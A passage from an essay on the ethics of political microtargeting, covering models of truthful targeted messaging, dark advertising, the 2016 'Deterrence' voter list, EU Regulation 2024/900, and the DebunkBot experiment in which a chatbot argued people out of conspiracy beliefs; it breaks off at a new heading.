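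The penalty from outsiders supports Mitchell, because it suggests that voters care about a candidate's promises to other people. It also gives candidates a motive to keep those promises quiet. Hersh and Schaffner cite earlier research that found candidates were more likely to raise divisive social issues in targeted mail than in television advertisements. However, a vow to work for a group is not an argument for a policy, and the respondents knew almost nothing else about Williams. Some may have rated him lower because they assumed that one promise was his whole programme. That would be the kind of mistake Peter's voters make, except that here it reduced the candidate's support.

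Robert Kennedy feared a penalty of this kind in 1960. Yet in a debate televised to both North and South that October, his brother John had said that people in every region were entitled to know what a president would do about equality in jobs, housing and education. By that standard, white Southerners were entitled to know about the call to Coretta King. The campaign announced it in a press release, and King publicly thanked Kennedy on leaving prison. Readers of the blue pamphlet were just as entitled to know how Smathers was presenting Kennedy to white voters, but the pamphlet left that out. They did have some warning, because Roy Wilkins, who led the civil rights organisation NAACP, had publicly criticised Kennedy for his ties to segregationists.

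## How true statements sent privately can change an election

In 1960 Kennedy needed votes from people who wanted opposite things on civil rights, and his campaign gave each side a different reason to trust him. In *Targeted Advertising in Elections*, the economist Titova (2025) includes the campaign's blue pamphlet among her examples and studies whether a candidate can win over voters on opposite sides of an issue without telling either side anything false. In her mathematical model he sometimes can, even in elections he would be sure to lose if everyone heard the same messages.

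### The challenger's problem

In the model, policies lie on a line from −1 on the far left to 1 on the far right. The status quo is at 0. A challenger wants to replace it with a policy at a point x, which he knows and the voters don't. Each voter has a favourite point and likes policies less the further they are from it. She votes for the challenger if she expects to like his policy at least as much as the status quo.

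The challenger can be vague but cannot lie. If his policy is at −0.3, he may say that it is between −0.5 and 0, or just that it is left of centre, but not that it is right of centre. Voters know that he wants to win and take this into account. Titova compares public advertising, in which everyone hears the same message, with targeted advertising, in which he privately sends each group its own message and so chooses both what to say and who hears it.

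Titova proves two theorems about when he has no chance at all:

1. He cannot win with public messages unless left voters alone, or right voters alone, are enough to elect him.
2. He cannot win even with private messages if every winning coalition has to include people whose favourite policy is the status quo. In all other elections, private messages can give him some chance.

Suppose 40 per cent of voters are on the left, 40 per cent are on the right and 20 per cent want no change. The challenger cannot win with public statements because neither wing has a majority, but he can win with private ones because the two wings together have a majority. If 60 per cent wanted no change, he could not win either way. His private win in the first election is surprising because the status quo is the median voter's favourite policy, and the standard theory of majority voting implies that such a policy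 is unbeatable.

### Working through an example

In Titova's main example, all left voters prefer −0.2, all right voters prefer 0.4, and the challenger needs both groups. Before he says anything, voters think his position is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1. A voter's loss from a policy is the square of its distance from her favourite point. The status quo is at 0, so a left voter's loss from it is 0.2², or 0.04, and a right voter's is 0.4², or 0.16.

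Public messages fail here because everyone who has heard the same messages expects the same average position from the challenger, so he always loses at least one group. With squared losses, a left voter can gain from the change only if that average is left of 0, and a right voter only if it is right of 0.

Instead, he privately tells left voters whether his position is between −0.4 and 0.2, and right voters whether it is between −0.4 and 0.8. A left voter who hears that he is in her range considers every point in it equally likely. Her expected loss is the average squared distance from −0.2, which is

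(0.2³ + 0.4³) / (3 × 0.6) = 0.072 / 1.8 = 0.04.

The 0.2 and 0.4 are the distances from her favourite point to the two ends of the range, and 0.6 is its width. The result equals her loss from the status quo, so she is just willing to vote for him. If the range ran up to 0.3, her expected loss would be about 0.063 and she would refuse. The same calculation for a right voter gives

(0.8³ + 0.4³) / (3 × 1.2) = 0.576 / 3.6 = 0.16,

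which again equals her loss from the status quo. Left voters now expect him to be at −0.1 on average and right voters expect 0.2, so each group thinks he leans its way.

| Challenger's true position | Left voters | Right voters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.7 | Reject | Reject | Loses |
| −0.3 | Approve | Approve | Wins, and right voters would have preferred the status quo |
| 0.1 | Approve | Approve | Wins, and left voters would have preferred the status quo |
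| 0.5 | Reject | Approve | Loses |

He wins whenever his position is in both ranges, from −0.4 to 0.2. That interval is 0.6 units long on a line of 2 units, so his chance of winning rises from zero to 30 per cent.

A challenger at 0.3 does not win over left voters by telling them, truthfully, that he is between −0.4 and 0.3, because they expect the usual message and assume the worst when they hear a different one. Titova proves that no strategy gives him more than 30 per cent in this election, and voters could be suspicious enough to give him less.

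If right voters instead prefer 0.5, the status quo gives them a loss of 0.25, and they will accept a challenger who says he is between −0.5 and 1. He can therefore win them over even when he is at −0.5, which is only 0.3 from the left voters' favourite point, while 0.2 is 0.4 away from it. So he changes the left voters' range to run from −0.5 to about 0.179, which loses a little on the right and gains more on the left. The new range is 0.679 wide, which raises his chance of winning to 33.96 per cent. The right has become more extreme, yet the winning policies have moved to the left, because right voters are now so unhappy with the status quo that they will take a bigger gamble to be rid of it.

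### Who loses when he wins

In the original example, left voters break even on average when the challenger wins, but right voters' average loss rises from 0.16 to 0.28. Right voters approved of the challenger partly because he might have been at 0.5, but a challenger at 0.5 never wins, because left voters learn that he is outside their range.

Any voters who prefer the status quo also lose whenever the challenger wins, although he never persuaded them of anything. They are in the same position as the patients in the Amarillo case, who stood to lose a drug because of an argument addressed to someone else. Nobody in the model has a false belief or reasons badly. The voters even know the challenger's strategy, so he doesn't mislead them as Peter misled his audience.

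If a right voter could read the left voters' message as well as her own, she would learn that the challenger was between −0.4 and 0.2. Her expected loss would be 0.28, and she would vote against him. No other message would work either once everyone had the same information. Titova therefore recommends publishing every campaign advertisement. The advertisements have to be published before the vote, and voters, or someone they listen to, have to read them.

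A sufficiently careful right voter would reject the challenger even without seeing the other message. Zeng (2024), commenting on an earlier version of the paper in *Discussion*, asked what would happen if voters were strategic, and Titova answers this in the 2025 version. A strategic right voter reasons that her vote matters only if left voters also approve, and that they approve only if he is between −0.4 and 0.2. She therefore rejects him, and his chance of winning falls back to zero. But in a large election almost nobody's vote decides the result, and people may vote mainly to express support. If voters care even slightly about expressing support, the challenger keeps some chance of winning.

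A vague but true statement can change an election even when every voter hears it. *Persuading Voters* (Castiglioni, Celli and Gatti, 2019) describes three voters and a candidate whose position is equally likely to be A, B or C. Each voter wants a different one. She gains 1 by voting for him if he holds her position and loses 1 if he does not, while voting for his rival always loses her a quarter. With no information, all three prefer the rival, and with full information two of them do. But if the candidate publicly rules out one of the two positions he does not hold, chosen at random, the two voters whose positions remain possible each see an even chance that he holds theirs. Each then expects to break even by voting for him, which is better than losing a quarter, so he always wins. Besides publicity, these voters need a chance to ask him which of the two positions he holds, which open advocacy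 would give them.

### Rivals, friends and data

Titova's challenger is the only candidate who advertises. If he were at 0.2, a rival who knew this and could reach left voters would tell them. Titova accepts that when both candidates can target voters equally well, voters end up choosing as if they knew everything. Van Gils, Müller and Prüfer (2024), in *Microtargeting, voters’ unawareness, and democracy*, explain how this happens in an earlier model by Schipper and Woo. A candidate who can write to one voter alone will tell her any fact that makes him look good to her, so she can take his silence as bad news. If he has to speak publicly, he might stay silent only to avoid annoying her neighbours. In that model, microtargeting helps voters. The challenger's advantage in Titova's model therefore depends on him having better data or better advertising tools than his opponent.

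His advantage also depends on left and right voters not showing each other their messages. It does not matter if left voters talk to each other, since they all received the same message. *Persuasion Gains and Losses from Peer Communication* (Kerman, Tenev and Zabarnyi, 2025) shows that in other settings a little conversation can even help the persuader. In its example, a firm needs five of nine clients to adopt its software. The clients all want good software, think there is a one in three chance that this product is good, and will adopt it if that chance reaches a half. The firm commits in advance to a rule for sending them private reports. If the product is good, all nine clients get a favourable report. If it is bad, there is a 90% chance that five clients picked at random get a favourable report and the other four get an unfavourable one, and a 10% chance that all nine get an unfavourable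 report.

A client with a favourable report finds the two explanations equally likely. The probability that the product is good is 1/3. The probability that the product is bad and she receives a favourable report is 2/3 × 9/10 × 5/9, which is also 1/3. She adopts the software. The firm reaches its five clients with probability 1/3 + 2/3 × 9/10, or 14/15.

If eight of the clients share their reports in pairs, the firm's best chance of success falls to 8/9. If all nine sit in a circle and each shares with both neighbours, the firm can redesign its reports and bring that chance back to 14/15. It drops to 2/3 only when everyone shares with everyone. Kerman and colleagues assume that the firm knows exactly who talks to whom, which few persuaders do. Still, their result is a reason to doubt that discussing politics with a few friends is enough to protect voters.

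Titova also assumes that the challenger knows what each voter wants, but *Who Do Parties Target?*, a study of 2.5 million Facebook and Instagram advertisements from 95 countries between 2020 and 2022, found that most campaigns selected people by simple criteria such as location and demographics. This weakens the case for fearing detailed psychological profiles. It is less reassuring about Titova's mechanism, which needs only two groups that want opposite things, because region and church membership were enough to identify such groups in 1960.

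### When voters cannot check what they hear

The challenger's messages work because voters know they are true. If candidates could lie, a challenger at 0.9 would also tell left voters that he was between −0.4 and 0.2, so they would have no reason to believe it. Titova concludes that, in her model, private messages that nobody can verify cannot win otherwise unwinnable elections. A law requiring candidates to tell the truth would not stop this challenger, and might help him by making his messages credible.

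Titova cites a 2015 model by Keith Schnakenberg in which even unverifiable statements work better in private when several policies are at stake, because the speaker can talk to different voters about different parts of his programme. Mills's politician did much the same at his three rallies.

Van Gils and colleagues study messages about a single question that voters can't verify. An interest group knows whether circumstances favour a more left-wing or a more right-wing policy, and may lie about it. Groups with radical views always push the same side. Moderate groups change sides with the facts, and want moderate voters, who would also change sides, to know the truth. If a moderate group must speak publicly, strongly partisan voters hear the truth too. It won't make them switch parties, but it helps them decide whether voting is worth the trouble. With microtargeting, the group has reason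 to mislead these partisans, so they sensibly ignore its messages and are worse off.

Van Gils and colleagues say that a group flips an election if the winner would have lost both with no news and with full information. They prove that no group can do this if voters know the sender's political position, because voters then ignore radical groups. If voters don't know who is behind a message, a radical group can flip the result, and microtargeting makes it better at doing so.

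In Titova's model, voters know who is writing to them, and the election result still changes. This is compatible with van Gils and colleagues' model, which makes different assumptions about what voters can check and what the messages are about. But the models support different remedies. Naming the sender would help voters in van Gils and colleagues' model but not those in Titova's, who need to see what the challenger told other people.

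In *Microtargeting and voters' unawareness*, Van Gils, Müller and Prüfer (2026) tested a simplified version of their model on 432 people in a Vienna laboratory. In each round, one player, the sender, told two "majority" voters and one "minority" voter which of two situations they were in, and could lie. Majority and minority voters earned most by voting for opposite parties. Only a ban on microtargeting combined with disclosure of the sender's interests reduced the sender's influence on the result. A ban alone backfired. When the sender shared the majority's interests, the party that suited the majority won about 52 per cent of the time under the ban, compared with 72 per cent without it.

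That drop is partly good news, since the sender had produced some of the earlier results that suited the majority by fooling the minority. With such a sender, the share of minority voters who voted in their own interest rose from about 33 to 49 per cent under the ban, apparently because the sender could no longer tell them one thing and the majority another. But minority voters gained little if anything overall, because senders who shared their interests told them the truth only about 40 per cent of the time under the ban, compared with 70 per cent without it.

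### Choosing which voters should think it over

In *Political Influence Through Microtargeting*, Eldar and Hidir (2025) keep the message fixed and change only who receives it. In their model, political content makes a voter reflect on where she stands, and she votes only if she prefers one candidate strongly enough to make the effort.

In their example, Lucy leans towards candidate A, and Ryan leans equally strongly towards candidate B. Each has about a 73 per cent chance of voting. If Ryan reads an article about the election, there is an 80 per cent chance that he becomes surer of B, which raises his chance of voting to roughly 80 per cent. There is a 20 per cent chance that he has doubts, which lowers his chance of voting to roughly 40 per cent. On average, the article makes him about one percentage point less likely to vote. It would have the same effect on Lucy, so candidate A gains by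 sending it to Ryan but not to Lucy.

The best targets depend on how much effort voting takes. Eldar and Hidir find that if voting is more often easy than hard, as one empirical estimate suggests, candidates gain by targeting their opponents' supporters. If it is more often hard, candidates gain by targeting their own. Where voting is compulsory, the best targets are opponents' supporters who are close to undecided.

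The article contains nothing false, and Ryan understands his own views better after reading it. Eldar and Hidir reasonably say that the outcome is "not straightforwardly problematic". But A sends it hoping that Ryan will stay at home. If he sent it because reflection is good for voters, he would want Lucy to have it too. Eldar and Hidir's real example is a 2010 campaign in Trinidad and Tobago, in which the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica encouraged young Black people to reject politics altogether. The company claimed to have lowered turnout enough to swing the election, though it had an interest in saying so. If the claim is true, the people who stayed at home may each have had a good reason, but other people their age who still wanted to be heard lost influence.

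### From a worse result to a wrong

Titova's example shows that even when every statement is true and every listener reasons well, a group can end up with a policy that it would have rejected if its members had shared what they knew. A defender of selection might argue that nothing can go wrong under these conditions, but a single counterexample refutes that claim, even if it is artificial. The example does not show that this happens often, or that private messages decided any actual election.

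Titova's two theorems also don't show that the challenger wronged anyone. That conclusion requires a moral premise, perhaps that people who make a decision together are entitled to the same information. Someone who thinks voters are responsible for finding out what candidates tell other people can accept both theorems and deny that the challenger did anything wrong. Titova also shows that the strategy still works if the challenger cares about the policy itself, so the right voters lose just as much whether he is a cynic or sincerely believes his policy is best.

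Titova's measure of a good result also favours the status quo whenever the two wings disagree about which way to move. In much of the American South in 1960, the status quo was segregation. Suppose a candidate could end it only by letting segregationists believe that he might keep it. Their loss would count in the model like anyone else's, but few people today would consider it a reason to keep segregation. If withholding his plans from them was pro tanto wrong, ending segregation was the strong justification he needed.

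## Political advertisements that most voters never see

Anyone who picked up the Kennedy campaign's blue pamphlet at church could keep it and show it to a neighbour or a reporter. An online advertisement can appear on one person's phone for a few seconds and then disappear. Critics use the term "dark advertising" for advertisements that a campaign sends to chosen people without posting them anywhere the general public can see.

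Vote Leave, the official campaign for Britain to leave the European Union in the 2016 referendum, put about 98 per cent of its advertising money into digital messages. *Dark Advertising and the Democratic Process* (Saunders, 2020) quotes at length from an account of the campaign that its director, Dominic Cummings, wrote afterwards. People kept asking Cummings when they could discuss posters, and advertising agencies thought he had blundered because they could not see what he was doing. By his account, journalists wrote a lot about a few tactical posters but published no reports on the digital spending. He may exaggerate how completely the press missed it, but someone who saw only the posters would have seen very little of the campaign.

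Unlike Mills's politician with his three rallies, Vote Leave had no second policy to hide, because every voter knew what it wanted. But a referendum campaign can still offer people incompatible reasons to support the same policy. It could tell one group that leaving would reduce immigration, and another that leaving would make it easier for their relatives outside Europe to join them. Since the campaign does not take office, voters cannot punish it at the next election for breaking either promise, so they have to challenge it before the vote.

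### Voters marked for "deterrence"

Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign used a database on almost 200 million American voters, which the British programme Channel 4 News later obtained. *Revealed*, by Rabkin, Basnett and colleagues, reports that an algorithm had sorted millions of people in 16 battleground states into eight "audiences" for tailored advertising. One audience was called "Deterrence". The campaign's chief data scientist later said publicly that it contained people the campaign hoped "don't show up to vote".

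The Deterrence audience included 3.5 million Black Americans. Black people made up 32 per cent of Georgia's population but 61 per cent of its Deterrence list, and 5.4 per cent of Wisconsin's population but 17 per cent of its list. Most Black voters support Democrats, so a list of Hillary Clinton's supporters whom the campaign hoped to discourage would probably have been disproportionately Black even if no one had sorted voters by race.

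People disagree about what the campaign did with the list. Brad Parscale, its digital director, said he was nearly certain it had run no advertising aimed at African Americans. But Rabkin and colleagues saw a confidential document in which Cambridge Analytica, the campaign's data consultancy, said the campaign had aimed a video at "AA" and spent $55,000 on it in Georgia alone. The video showed Clinton referring to Black youths as "super predators". According to The Washington Post's *Cambridge Analytica and the RNC suppressed Black voters in 2016* (2020), Trump's re-election campaign called the Channel 4 report "fake news", and an aide who had handled data in 2016 said the campaign never used the material.

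The document contradicts Parscale, but it does not show that the campaign used the Deterrence list to choose who saw the video. Outsiders cannot check, because Facebook had no public archive of advertisements in 2016 and many of the campaign's posts could disappear once the campaign stopped paying for them. The effect on the election is even less certain. Black turnout fell that year for the first time in 20 years, but Barack Obama was also no longer on the ballot.

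Suppose the campaign did send the video to people on the list. Clinton had used the phrase, and Black voters had good reason to care about it. The video aired on television 402 times in October 2016, so it was hardly secret. Giving a voter a true reason to think less of an opponent is ordinary campaigning, even if the voter responds by staying home.

A candidate who wants a voter's support has to offer her something she can hold him to later, but one who only wants her to stay at home need not offer her anything and has no reason to care what she wants once he is in office. Jamal Watkins of the NAACP told Channel 4 that his organisation used similar data to encourage people to vote, never to work out whom it could keep at home. The name of the list exposed the campaign's aim, which publishing the video would not have done, since millions of people had already seen it.

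### The publicity objection

Critics of targeted advertisements usually object to their content, such as racist or misleading claims. The philosopher Giles Howdle argues in *Microtargeting, Dogwhistles, and Deliberative Democracy* (2023) that microtargeting is wrong whatever the advertisements say. He makes the same argument about dogwhistles, which are phrases that most people take at face value but that carry a further message for some listeners. In an example from the philosopher Jennifer Saul, an American politician who would be condemned for demanding harsher measures against Black criminals can safely call for a crackdown on "inner city" crime.

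Howdle starts from a deliberative theory of democracy, in which a vote legitimises its result only if adequate public deliberation came first. Citizens cannot deliberate together about campaign promises that only some of them have heard. Microtargeting and dogwhistles break up the public's knowledge of what politicians have said, which Howdle calls "information Balkanisation". This makes politicians harder to hold to account. He concludes that both practices are anti-democratic and that political actors should generally avoid them.

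The political theorists Robert Goodin and Michael Saward had already drawn a narrower conclusion about dogwhistles, and Saunders extends it to dark advertising. Goodin and Saward imagine a conservative party that quietly signals support for racist policies. Half its voters back it for that reason, and the other half for its traditionally decent policies on race. The party wins and has the right to govern, but it cannot claim that voters endorsed either policy. Saul goes further, arguing that if many people vote on that single issue, the party may also lack a meaningful right to govern.

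Goodin and Saward's argument is easier to accept than Howdle's, but it applies only when a party sends conflicting messages. Howdle's also covers honest, consistent messages, where it seems too broad. Suppose a candidate sends Polish speakers an advertisement in Polish about her plan for the buses, and posts it with a translation on her website. She has chosen her audience, but anyone can read what she told them. Howdle has a good objection to hiding campaign claims from the public, which microtargeting makes easy, but a campaign can target voters without hiding what it tells them.

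The secrecy is also easy to overlook. *Pseudo-public political speech* suggests that microtargeted advertisements are a problem partly because they blur the distinction between private messages and forms of speech that used to be public, such as billboards. A voter who sees something that looks like a poster may well assume that her neighbours are seeing it too.

Some critics think that supporters of publicity expect too much candour from politicians. Tillyris (2023), in *Dog-whistling and democracy*, accepts that some dogwhistles are dangerous but argues that they may be a "lesser vice" than a politics of zealous candour, because democratic politicians work in messy conditions that often make dogwhistling necessary. That fairly describes Kennedy's position in 1960. The argument does much less to justify a campaign that wants people not to vote, since that campaign isn't trying to hold a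 coalition together.

### A democracy without public discussion

Saunders thinks dark advertising harms democracy but doubts that democracy strictly requires public discussion. To test whether it does, he imagines a world called Democracy 2.0. Its parties have equal money, offer thoughtful policies and never deceive or manipulate anyone. All campaigning happens online, and each citizen privately receives information from every party. Citizens are well informed and vote in line with their interests and values.

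He then adjusts the example to meet objections. If these citizens seem too passive, he lets them correspond with the parties one to one. If they seem unlikely to understand each other, he has the parties send them material about other people's lives and feelings. Saunders grants that citizens who never discuss politics with each other would miss something valuable, such as reaching a shared understanding. Still, he thinks Democracy 2.0 is a democracy, though not an ideal one.

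This is a reasonable reply to anyone who says that democracy is impossible without public discussion. But Saunders assumes that citizens are well informed, and it is hard to see how they could know that a party was telling everyone the same thing. He also adds regulators who monitor the private correspondence, so somebody in Democracy 2.0 can compare what different citizens hear, which is part of the purpose of publicity.

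Saunders does not think the example excuses actual campaigns. Real parties have unequal money and sometimes deceive people, and citizens are often poorly informed. Public discussion helps protect citizens, and dark advertising lets a campaign avoid it. He adds that the problem is old, but better data has made it worse. Candidates who toured by train could say different things in different towns, confident that nobody would notice.

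### Who pays and who is easily persuaded

Christiano is more concerned with inequality than with secrecy. In *Algorithms, Manipulation, and Democracy* (2022), he argues that citizens should have equal shares of effective political power, and that once everyone has a vote, much of the remaining inequality comes from information. Some people can pay to send political messages, and some are better than others at judging the messages they receive.

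He illustrates this with two groups, Employers and Employees. Employers have to understand law and politics to do their jobs, so they learn a lot without trying to, both at work and from friends in similar jobs. Employees follow orders and learn little about politics at work or from their friends, who are in the same position. Wealthier people also pay for most campaigning. The people best able to pay for targeted messages are therefore also the best at resisting them, while those least able to resist receive messages from people whose interests differ from their own.

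Christiano does not think microtargeting is always manipulative, since a platform could use the same data to show people views they disagree with. He calls his argument "extremely speculative", but if he is right, publishing every advertisement would help some voters much more than others. An Employee could look up an advertisement and still have nobody to tell her what was wrong with it. He prefers better schools, stronger unions and more say for workers in running their firms, and he cites studies in which union members knew more about economic issues than other people in the same jobs.

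Mráz (2023) argues in *A Polarization-Containing Ethics of Campaign Advertising* that companies that carry political advertisements should refuse to target them online. At a rally in a farming town, a voter knows that the candidate is addressing farmers, and she has some chance of finding out what he said in the capital. Online, she cannot easily tell which group she is in or what other groups are seeing. A label explaining why she received an advertisement would not help much, because she would have to study the label on every advertisement and find out what the candidate had told everyone else.

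Mráz mainly fears that candidates will seek out the people most receptive to messages that portray legitimate opponents as enemies. He admits that targeting also has benefits, such as saving voters the effort of finding information that matters to them. He therefore treats the platforms' duty as one that other considerations can outweigh, and leaves open whether the law should enforce it.

### The defence of targeting

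Kreiss (2017) argues in *Micro-targeting, the quantified persuasion* that these worries depend on an idealised picture of democracy in which citizens gather information and vote for the policies they prefer. He cites decades of research suggesting that most people vote out of loyalty to a party and to social groups. Campaigns find it very hard to change voters' minds, partly because they lack reliable data on who is undecided, so they mostly use targeting to motivate people who already agree with them. In one of his examples, Clinton's campaign invited people to wish her a happy birthday, a message that would have appealed to few Republicans. Kreiss also warns that advertisements meant to discourage an opponent's supporters can backfire, because those supporters may rally round a candidate under attack.

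This is good evidence against the idea that targeted advertisements control voters. But a small effect on each person can matter in a close election. If an advertisement changes one vote in a thousand, showing it to ten million people changes about ten thousand votes. Howdle's objection also does not depend on large effects. Someone who votes out of loyalty to a group still has reason to want to know what her party is promising that group's rivals.

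The Institute for Free Speech, an American organisation that opposes restrictions on political speech, defends targeting on behalf of people with little money. A new movement may have only a few scattered supporters and cannot afford to advertise to everyone to find them. Targeting also lets candidates reach people who do not speak English, and helps newcomers raise small donations to compete with well-known incumbents. Brennan made the same efficiency argument for Shapero's short mailing list, but the Institute adds that a ban would hurt poor campaigns most.

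This is a strong argument against banning targeting, but a weak one for keeping the advertisements secret. A small movement could publish its advertisements and still target them, as Shapero could have done with his letter, and publishing them might also attract supporters its data had missed.

### People whom campaigns leave out

A report by the University of Manchester (2021) lists "political redlining" among the risks of microtargeting. The term refers to campaigns excluding some groups from political communication, much as American banks once refused to lend in certain neighbourhoods. A policy brief from the London School of Economics, which Saunders quotes, describes how this exclusion could reinforce itself. Campaigns contact people who live in marginal seats or seem undecided. People who rarely vote hear little from campaigns, which gives them even less reason to vote, so the next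 campaign ignores them too.

Campaigns chose whom to approach long before they had online data. The Institute for Free Speech points out that canvassers do not knock on every door. Skipping someone to save money does not insult her in the way Galley's professor insulted Rebecca. But when every party skips the same people for the same reason, those people lose influence, even though no single party has treated them very badly. Publishing the advertisements would let them see what the parties are telling others, but would not give any party a reason to seek their votes.

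Sometimes the platform leaves out people whom the campaign did not mean to exclude. *Gender-based discrepancies in the algorithmic delivery of political ads on social media* (2026) examined more than 110,000 advertisements that parties and candidates ran on Facebook and Instagram in 25 countries during the 2024 European elections. It reports that the platform's software delivered them unevenly to men and women. A candidate might pay to reach all adults in her district and still reach mostly men. The women who missed her advertisement would be no better informed than if she had excluded them deliberately.

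### What European law now requires

The European Union's Regulation 2024/900 restricts how campaigns choose audiences and makes them disclose their choices. Its preamble warns that advertisers can exploit people's vulnerabilities by reaching them when they are sensitive to a certain message, and that selective outreach fragments public debate. The law defines targeting as using personal data to send a political advertisement only to certain people or to keep it from them, and applies the same rules to software that decides who sees an advertisement.

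Since 10 October 2025, online political advertisers and platforms may use personal data in this way only if:

- whoever controls the data collected it from the person herself;
- she explicitly agreed to its use for political advertising, separately from any other consent;
- they do not profile people using sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, religion or political opinions.

They also may not target anyone they know to be at least a year below voting age. People who refuse consent must still be able to use the service, without political advertisements. Parties can send newsletters to their members and subscribers, as long as they do not use personal data to decide who gets which message. In the three months before an election, sponsors from outside the EU generally cannot buy advertising about it.

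Every political advertisement, in print or online, must carry a label identifying its sponsor and stating whether it was targeted. A longer notice must give the cost and the source of the money. If the advertisement was targeted, the notice must also describe the groups targeted, the kinds of data used, any use of AI, and the criteria for including and excluding people, with "the reasons for choosing those parameters".

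European law thus asks campaigns to state why they chose the people they target. In an honest notice for the Deterrence list, the campaign would have said that it hoped these people would not vote. It might instead have said, less honestly, that they were likely to be interested in Clinton's record, and without a leaked database an official would have struggled to prove that it had another reason. But the restrictions on data would probably have stopped the list before any notice was needed, since few people would agree to let a campaign use their data to keep them from voting.

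### After Meta and Google left

The two largest sellers of online advertising decided not to work under these rules, though politicians can still post for free. Google announced in Kroeber-Riel's *An update on political advertising in the European Union* (November 2024) that it would stop carrying political advertisements in the EU. Meta, which owns Facebook, stopped on 6 October 2025. It complained in *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025) of legal uncertainty and of limits on targeting that it said would make advertisements less relevant.

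The regulation did not require Meta and Google to stop running political advertisements. It permits targeting with consent, which its preamble says can be useful for informing citizens, and it permits advertisements shown to everyone. Mráz wanted platforms to give up targeted political advertising, but the two companies also stopped running untargeted political advertisements.

AlgoSoc's *What data reveals about Meta and Google's political ad ban* (2025) reports that in eight of ten EU countries, centre-left and centre-right parties had together bought at least half of all party advertising on Meta. Smaller parties that represent pensioners or particular regions had also used targeting to find their voters, as the Institute for Free Speech would expect. So had local candidates who needed to reach a single town.

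Who Targets Me, a group that tracks political advertising, argues in *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU's political ad regulation* that platforms' withdrawal from political advertising helped the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD). German parties and other political actors spent about €14 million on online advertisements in the three months before the 2025 federal election. The AfD accounted for 2.75 per cent of political spending on the major platforms, while the Greens spent about ten times as much. The group argues that the withdrawal took a tool away from the AfD's rivals but left in place the recommendation software that favours emotional posts. It thinks this probably helped shape the result of the 2026 state election in Saxony-Anhalt.

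The spending figures show which parties lost advertising as a tool, but not how many votes they had been winning with it. The AfD had already doubled its share of the national vote in 2025, when its rivals could still buy all the advertisements they wanted. If Kreiss is right that campaigns change few minds, losing the advertisements should not have hurt the other parties much. But the evidence counts against Mráz's hope that platforms could contain polarisation by refusing targeted advertisements, because divisive messages can spread without anyone paying for them. AlgoSoc describes a Dutch page that published racist AI-generated images and attracted more engagement than any national politician's page. Journalists discovered that two members of parliament were running it.

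The withdrawal did not end paid advertising either. SEE Check's *The Consequences of Meta's Political Ad Ban* reports that 14 candidates from Hungary's ruling party placed 181 political advertisements on Facebook in January 2026, and that Meta removed only 19. The others avoided explicit party branding. Before the ban, advertisements like these could have appeared in Meta's archive with the sponsor's name.

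Researchers also lost older records when Google deleted seven years of its European archive. AlgoSoc examined the disclosures that 65 campaigns in the 2025 Dutch election made under the new law and found that only 43 named the media they used. The old archives had serious faults too, and Open Terms Archive's *Political Advertising After the TTPA* observes that voluntary schemes never gave the public a consistent view of political influence online. Even so, voters could probably find out more about online campaigns in the year before the transparency law took effect than in the year after.

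### An archive that few people read

Regulation 2024/900 also provides for a single public archive of online political advertisements and their notices. Anyone can search the archive, which must keep each advertisement for seven years. According to the European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*, a pilot version opened on 12 October 2026, and the Commission has not yet announced when the first full version will start.

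Few voters will ever use an archive of political advertisements. That alone does not mean it fails the test of publicity, just as a council meeting is not secret because most of the town stayed at home. One attentive reader may be enough, because a rival who finds two incompatible promises can tell both groups of voters, and a candidate who expects this will be less likely to make them. An archive can therefore protect people who have never heard of it. Mráz is right that ordinary voters cannot study every notice, but journalists and opposing campaigns have good reasons to do it for them.

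Comparing the advertisements in the archive takes time, though. Large platforms must enter an advertisement as soon as it appears, but smaller publishers have up to 72 hours, so one they run on the eve of an election may not be archived until after the count. There may also be too many versions for a person to check. Trump's 2016 campaign posted almost six million versions of its Facebook advertisements, and looking at each for ten seconds would take nearly two years without stopping. Most versions presumably differed only slightly, and because the archive must be readable by software, a program could pick out the ones that conflict.

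A journalist who finds a misleading advertisement must still reach the people who saw it. They may not read her newspaper, and they may include many of Christiano's Employees, who have few well-informed friends to pass the story on. These Employees depend on a union, a local reporter or someone else they trust to notice the story and tell them. The archive also covers only online advertising, so it would not include a modern version of the blue pamphlet, handed out on paper at churches.

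A label informs only the people who receive the advertisement, so a voter whom the campaign has excluded never sees it. In the archive, she could read both the advertisement and the campaign's reasons for excluding her. She would find no political advertisements there from Meta or Google unless they return to the market.

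## Chatbots that argue with people thought to be mistaken

Campaigns tend to ignore voters who seem unlikely to be persuaded by any argument. Many psychologists would have put believers in conspiracy theories in that group, because a leading explanation is that such beliefs satisfy a need for certainty or control, which evidence does not address. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) sought out these believers and had a chatbot argue with them.

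Choosing people to persuade because they are mistaken resembles choosing them by need, as Nora did when she wrote to Amina. But Amina had no opinion about the pipes, whereas someone who believes the moon landing was a hoax already has an opinion and thinks the persuader needs correcting.

### The DebunkBot experiment

Costello and his co-authors asked participants in American online surveys to describe a conspiracy theory they found convincing and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo condensed each answer into a single statement, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly assigned those who rated it at least 50 to one of two kinds of conversation with the chatbot. In the treatment group, the chatbot, later known as DebunkBot, received the participant's reasons and an instruction to "very effectively persuade" them to give up the belief. The control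 group chatted with it about doctors, firefighters, or cats and dogs. Each conversation had three rounds and took about eight minutes.

In the first experiment, with 774 people, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group, and in a larger second experiment the difference was 12.3 points. About 27 per cent of the treated participants in the first experiment ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2 per cent of the controls. The treated participants' belief had not significantly recovered after ten days or after two months. Belief fell by about 6 points even among people who called the theory extremely important to them. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the chatbot's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.

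Most participants still believed their theory afterwards. The psychologist Robbie Sutton said in the Science News article *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories* that the longings behind such beliefs remain. He compared a conspiracy theory to junk food: "You eat it, but you’re still hungry." If he is right, people who give up one theory should soon pick up another. The experiment offers slight evidence against this, since treated participants' average belief in 15 well-known conspiracy theories also fell by about 3 points and was still lower two months later.

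About one participant in eighty named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret programme of mind-control experiments. The chatbot had instructions to talk these people out of their beliefs too. It apparently failed, though there were too few of them to be sure. A persuader who picks people for being wrong has to be right himself, but nobody checked whether these beliefs were false before the chatbot started arguing.

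### What later experiments added

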